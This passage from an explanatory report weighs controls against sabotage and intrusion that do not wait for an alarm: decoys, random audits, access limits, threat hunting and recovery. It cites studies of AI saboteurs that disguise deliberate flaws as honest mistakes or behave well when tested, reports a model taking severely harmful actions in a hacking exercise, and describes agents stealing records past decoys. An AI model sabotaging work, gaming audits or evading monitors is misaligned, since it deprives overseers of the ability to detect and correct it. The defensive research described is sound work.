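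The harmless models made this harder because they behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic releases. The automated auditor would have succeeded without help against one of the released models. How well an audit works therefore depends partly on how much odd but harmless behavior surrounds the sabotage.

The most relevant result for low-signal sabotage comes from a separate check of the models' work, in which Treutlein and colleagues used a grader to look for flaws that could be deliberate. The grader found some in the harmless models' work as well. When it looked for clear sabotage, it found none in the harmless models' work. All three saboteurs committed clear sabotage some of the time, so the auditor had evidence to find.

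Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage always looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare the model's average performance with what it should be able to achieve, and they had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively. A model might also behave well whenever it noticed it was being tested.

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave in the PyPI incident, because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise of this kind, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test,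 because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behavior.

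## Trials of controls that do not wait for an alarm

An auditor who reads an AI model's work can detect sabotage only if it looks different from an honest mistake. Some controls depend less on that difference. A company can plant fake files that nobody has a reason to open, check randomly chosen work, make certain actions impossible, or prepare to recover from an intrusion it missed.

### Decoys

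A decoy is a fake account, file or machine that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Suppose Ruth's employer adds a file for an invented customer to its claims system. The customer has no claims, so staff have no reason to open the file. An intruder using Ruth's password can't tell it from the real ones, and if he opens it, he leaves a record that staff almost never leave in their normal work.

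Suppose there is a 2% chance that an intruder is inside this month. An intruder would open the fake file 30% of the time, and an honest employee would open it by mistake in 1% of months. If someone opens it, the chance of an intruder rises to about 38%, which easily justifies a phone call. If nobody does, the chance falls only to 1.4%.

The best evidence on decoys comes from the Tularosa Study, in which professional red-teamers each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the results for 123 of them. Every network had 50 real machines, and about half also had 50 decoys that answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers warned some participants in each group that there might be deception on the network.

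| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported, average | Time to first decoy alert, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | – |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | – |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 21 minutes |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 12 minutes |

Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The warning didn't help participants avoid this. Participants who were warned set off their first alert sooner, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

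However, these intruders were noisy. They had one day to explore a whole network, though over half said their usual jobs last a week or more. No defenders were watching, and the average participant who faced decoys set off more than 12,000 decoy alerts. Half the machines were decoys, so someone who contacted three machines at random would have had an 88% chance of hitting at least one. With ten decoys among 1,000 machines, the chance would be 3%. An intruder who already knows which machine to target may never touch a decoy.

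*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a three-person red team attacked a working research network in four rounds. In the first, the team didn't know about the decoys and aimed 83% of its attacks at them, although they made up only 19% of the machines. Before the last round, the team read the decoy system's user guide and then avoided setting off alerts. To do so, it had to use slower, older methods and avoid sending any traffic of its own, so the decoys still hindered the team even though they no longer revealed it.

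A later trial used lures meant mainly to mislead intruders. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 61 people spent two days trying to steal data from a simulated small business. The lures included a note containing passwords and fake administrator accounts with no special privileges. In the main comparison, the 22 people who faced lures aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the one workable route through the network, compared with 67.8% for the 20 who did not. The group that faced lures also set off more alarms on one of the machines.

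The diversion was substantial, but the two groups took part a few months apart, and the fake administrator accounts had no clear effect on how people used such accounts. Most participants did not get past the second of 12 stages, so the trial provides little evidence about intruders skilled enough to reach the end.

AI agents can ignore decoys too. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) told a small language model to steal records from a mock service that had several decoys and leaked a real access key. In two runs, each with a different arrangement of decoys, the model found the real key, took the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then put a fake key on the page where the real one had been. Another small model, whose instructions pointed it to that page, used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut it off each time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*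 (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized.

But agents doing legitimate work may also use decoys. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, one such agent already had the correct key but used the fake one and lost access. Decoys depend on legitimate users leaving them alone, so a company that uses AI agents can expect more false alarms. Ghifiardi's lockouts lasted 15 minutes, which limits the damage from a mistake.

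The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran a pilot of decoys with 121 organizations, and ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results so far. Decoys are cheap to create, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that they need constant tuning and that badly configured ones can miss intruders, create false confidence or even give intruders a way in. The NCSC also found it hard to measure outcomes. About 90% of organizations preferred not to advertise their decoys, although the Tularosa results suggest that a vague warning does no harm.

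### Random audits

A random audit doesn't depend on the intruder touching anything in particular. Reviewers check actions chosen at random, so an action that looks ordinary is as likely to be reviewed as any other.

Suppose reviewers check 5% of actions and recognize 80% of the bad ones they see. They would catch a single bad action 4% of the time, and at least one of 20 bad actions about 56% of the time. They would have a 22% chance of catching the thief who takes six files through Ruth's account, compared with 8% for the daily threshold of 53 files.

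The selection doesn't depend on how an action looks, but a reviewer who reads only the log has to judge the action by how it looks. If such reviewers recognize 10% of the bad acts they review instead of 80%, their chance of catching at least one of 20 bad acts falls from 56% to about 10%. Asking Ruth why she opened a file would often work better, because she would say that she hadn't if someone else had used her account.

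Auditing opened files takes time. The company's 200 claims handlers open about 8,000 files a day, so auditing 5% of them means 400 reviews. At ten minutes each, that would take more than eight full-time reviewers. If customers' bank details change only 50 times a day, one reviewer could check every change.

Random audits are weaker against many small defects, as with the AI saboteur whose defect rate is 6% instead of 5%. Reviewers would expose it 98% of the time if they checked all 10,000 of its tasks, but only about 10% of the time if they checked a random 500, even if they found every defect in those 500.

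Governments have tested audits on a much larger scale. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Randomly chosen villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to come, while the others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. To estimate how much money was missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and wages, and compared their own cost estimates with the villages' accounts.

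The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical village project of around $8,800. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken judged these savings more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

Even so, almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The audits worked better where village heads had more to lose from exposure. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years.

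Some of the corruption may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Announcing an audit made relatives of the road project's head about 14 percentage points more likely to work on it. A company that audits only file access might likewise push a dishonest employee toward misconduct it doesn't audit.

Brazil chooses municipalities for audit by public lottery. In one experiment, the federal audit agency told the mayors of 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, found that the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. They found no effect on the quality of health care or on compliance with the rules for cash payments to poor families.

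Their explanation is that officials have to document each step of a purchase, so an auditor can prove that something went wrong, and the penalties include prison. If a patient complains that a clinic was closed, the staff can deny it. Compliance was already high for the cash payments, which left little to improve. Similarly, an audit of an AI agent's work would be more useful if the company required the agent to record what it changed and which instruction called for the change.

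How long the effect lasts is less certain. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption in Brazilian municipalities by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* (Ferrali and Kim) found a short-run improvement among bureaucrats only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

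Officials who misuse public money resemble employees who misuse their own access, because both can lose their jobs or go to prison. A foreign intruder has much less to fear from an audit. The chance of catching him can be calculated the same way, but the deterrent effect measured in Indonesia and Brazil probably doesn't apply to him.

### Limits on what an account can do

Preventive controls can limit harm even if nobody recognizes the attacker. Ghifiardi's study tested a preventive fix with and without a decoy. In each of 60 sessions, a model tried to steal records from one of three versions of a service.

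| Version of the service | Sessions in which the model stole records | Sessions in which the service cut the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak stopped the thefts. The fake key didn't reduce them further, but it alerted the defender to the attempts, which closing the leak alone could not do. The trial was small, and with 20 sessions the true success rate against the closed version could be as high as 16%. The setup also favored prevention, because the service had only one planted weakness and the model was far less capable than the best ones. A stronger attacker would look for another way in.

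Nobody needed the leaked key for honest work, so closing the leak did not inconvenience users. Other restrictions take away something people use. One is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 customers and Ruth is handling 60 claims, each from a different customer. If her account can open only those 60 files, an intruder using it can steal at most 60, however normal his activity looks. But Ruth can no longer cover for a sick colleague until someone gives her access. If ten handlers a day need extra access and each waits half an hour, the company loses five hours of work a day.

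Separating networks applies the same idea to machines and would have limited the intruders in Littleton. The drawback is that administrators need more logins and have to keep the permitted connections up to date.

In the Brazilian data, corruption was less common in purchases made by open auction than in those where officials had more choice of supplier, and a higher risk of audit reduced corruption only in the second group. This suggests that rules limiting discretion can prevent some of the corruption that audits would otherwise deter. The comparison isn't an experiment, however, and the purchases that go to auction may differ in kind from those that don't. Zamboni and Litschig also cite Italian research in which giving officials more discretion did not worsen some purchasing results and may have improved them, so strict rules may lead to worse purchasing.

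Phishing-resistant login removes one way to impersonate Ruth. She signs in with a physical key or a registered device that responds only to the genuine site, so a fake site can't collect anything an intruder could reuse. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, stolen credentials and voice phishing together accounted for about a fifth of the break-ins whose entry method was known. Even a perfect login check would not prevent most initial break-ins, though it would make passwords stolen later less useful. It wouldn't stop someone who controls Ruth's laptop after she has signed in. Staff also lose their keys, so an intruder may call the help desk, claim to be Ruth and ask for a replacement.

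Two-person approval prevents anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. Whether it works depends on what the second person knows. In the villages Olken studied, the project team received its money in three installments, and an open village meeting had to approve the accounts before the second and third. An average of about 24% of spending still went missing. Usually only 30 to 50 of the roughly 2,500 adults attended, and most of them belonged to the village elite.

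Olken also tested whether wider participation would help. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. Missing wages fell, but missing spending on materials did not, and the overall reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Workers had a personal reason to check their wages, while each villager could leave checking the sand and gravel to someone else.

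For the same reason, a second claims handler who sees only what is on Ruth's screen may approve an intruder's change to a customer's bank details. The customer is a much better second approver. The company could call the phone number it had on file before the request and ask whether the change is genuine. At five minutes a call, checking 50 changes a day would take about four hours of staff time, and a change would be delayed whenever the customer didn't answer.

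### Threat hunting and long log retention

Threat hunting means searching records for an intruder without waiting for an alarm. Its main advantage over a permanent detector is that it can use rules that produce more false alarms. Suppose a rule flags 300 sessions a day, and an analyst can check 12 an hour. Running the rule continuously would keep about three analysts busy. Checking one day's results each quarter would take one analyst about three days, although it would miss an intruder who did nothing that day.

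The benefit of hunting depends heavily on what the hunters can recognize. If a company hunts once a quarter and each hunt has an independent 50% chance of finding an intruder, it will take about four and a half months on average to find him. If the chance is 5%, as it might be for a clean attack, the average is nearly five years. Even that is optimistic because it assumes the hunts are independent, and hunters who repeat a search will miss the same intruder for the same reason.

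No one seems to have tested hunting in a trial like the Brazilian lottery, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. These suggest that a specific lead helps a great deal. Microsoft found Volt Typhoon's other victims, and Anthropic found its first three incidents, after learning from a known case what to look for.

The best argument for keeping logs longer is that investigators often get leads late. If the early logs are gone, they may never learn which files an intruder took, and the company may have to warn every customer. Keeping logs for 400 days instead of 90 would take about four and a half times the storage. That would be long enough to cover an intrusion of average length in the BRICKSTORM cases, but not the longest ones.

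### Recovery after a missed intrusion

The company can recover from an attack even if it noticed nothing until the damage was done. If an intruder deletes the claims database, the company can restore it from a backup, provided he couldn't delete the backup too. The safest backup is therefore one that no everyday login can change, including an administrator's.

A company may have a backup that it can't use. Suppose a restoration needs a readable copy of the data, the key to decrypt it, the right software and staff who know the procedure. If each has an independent 90% chance of being ready, all four will be ready only about 66% of the time. A rehearsal can reveal what is missing before an emergency, though it takes staff time and perhaps some spare machines.

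A quiet intruder also makes it harder to choose which backup to restore. If he has been inside for 122 days, the median in Mandiant's espionage cases, and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every backup may contain his changes. Staff can reinstall programs from a trusted source and restore only the data, but this takes longer. If he altered a few bank details in the data, staff also need a record of past changes to find and reverse those edits.

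Recovery cannot undo data theft. Once someone has copied customers' bank details, restoring the database won't take the copy away from them, and neither will a log that shows when they made it.

### One intruder, several controls

Each of these controls can also fail. An intruder can leave decoys alone, a reviewer can believe a false explanation, and someone with very limited access can still use it to do harm. Using several controls helps only if the same attack doesn't get past all of them.

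Suppose an outsider takes six files through Ruth's account. The fake customer file has a 30% chance of exposing him, and the random audit has a 22% chance. If the two chances are independent, at least one control will catch him about 45% of the time. They might well be close to independent, because the first depends on which files he opens and the second on random selection.

If Ruth herself is the thief, the fake file and the reviewer are both less likely to catch her. She knows which customers are hers, so she has no reason to open the fake file, and she can invent a reason for opening a real one if a reviewer asks. A call to the customer could still reveal that she had changed his bank details, but not that she had copied them onto paper. The limit on her account would still apply, so she could steal the details of only 60 customers at a time instead of 100,000.
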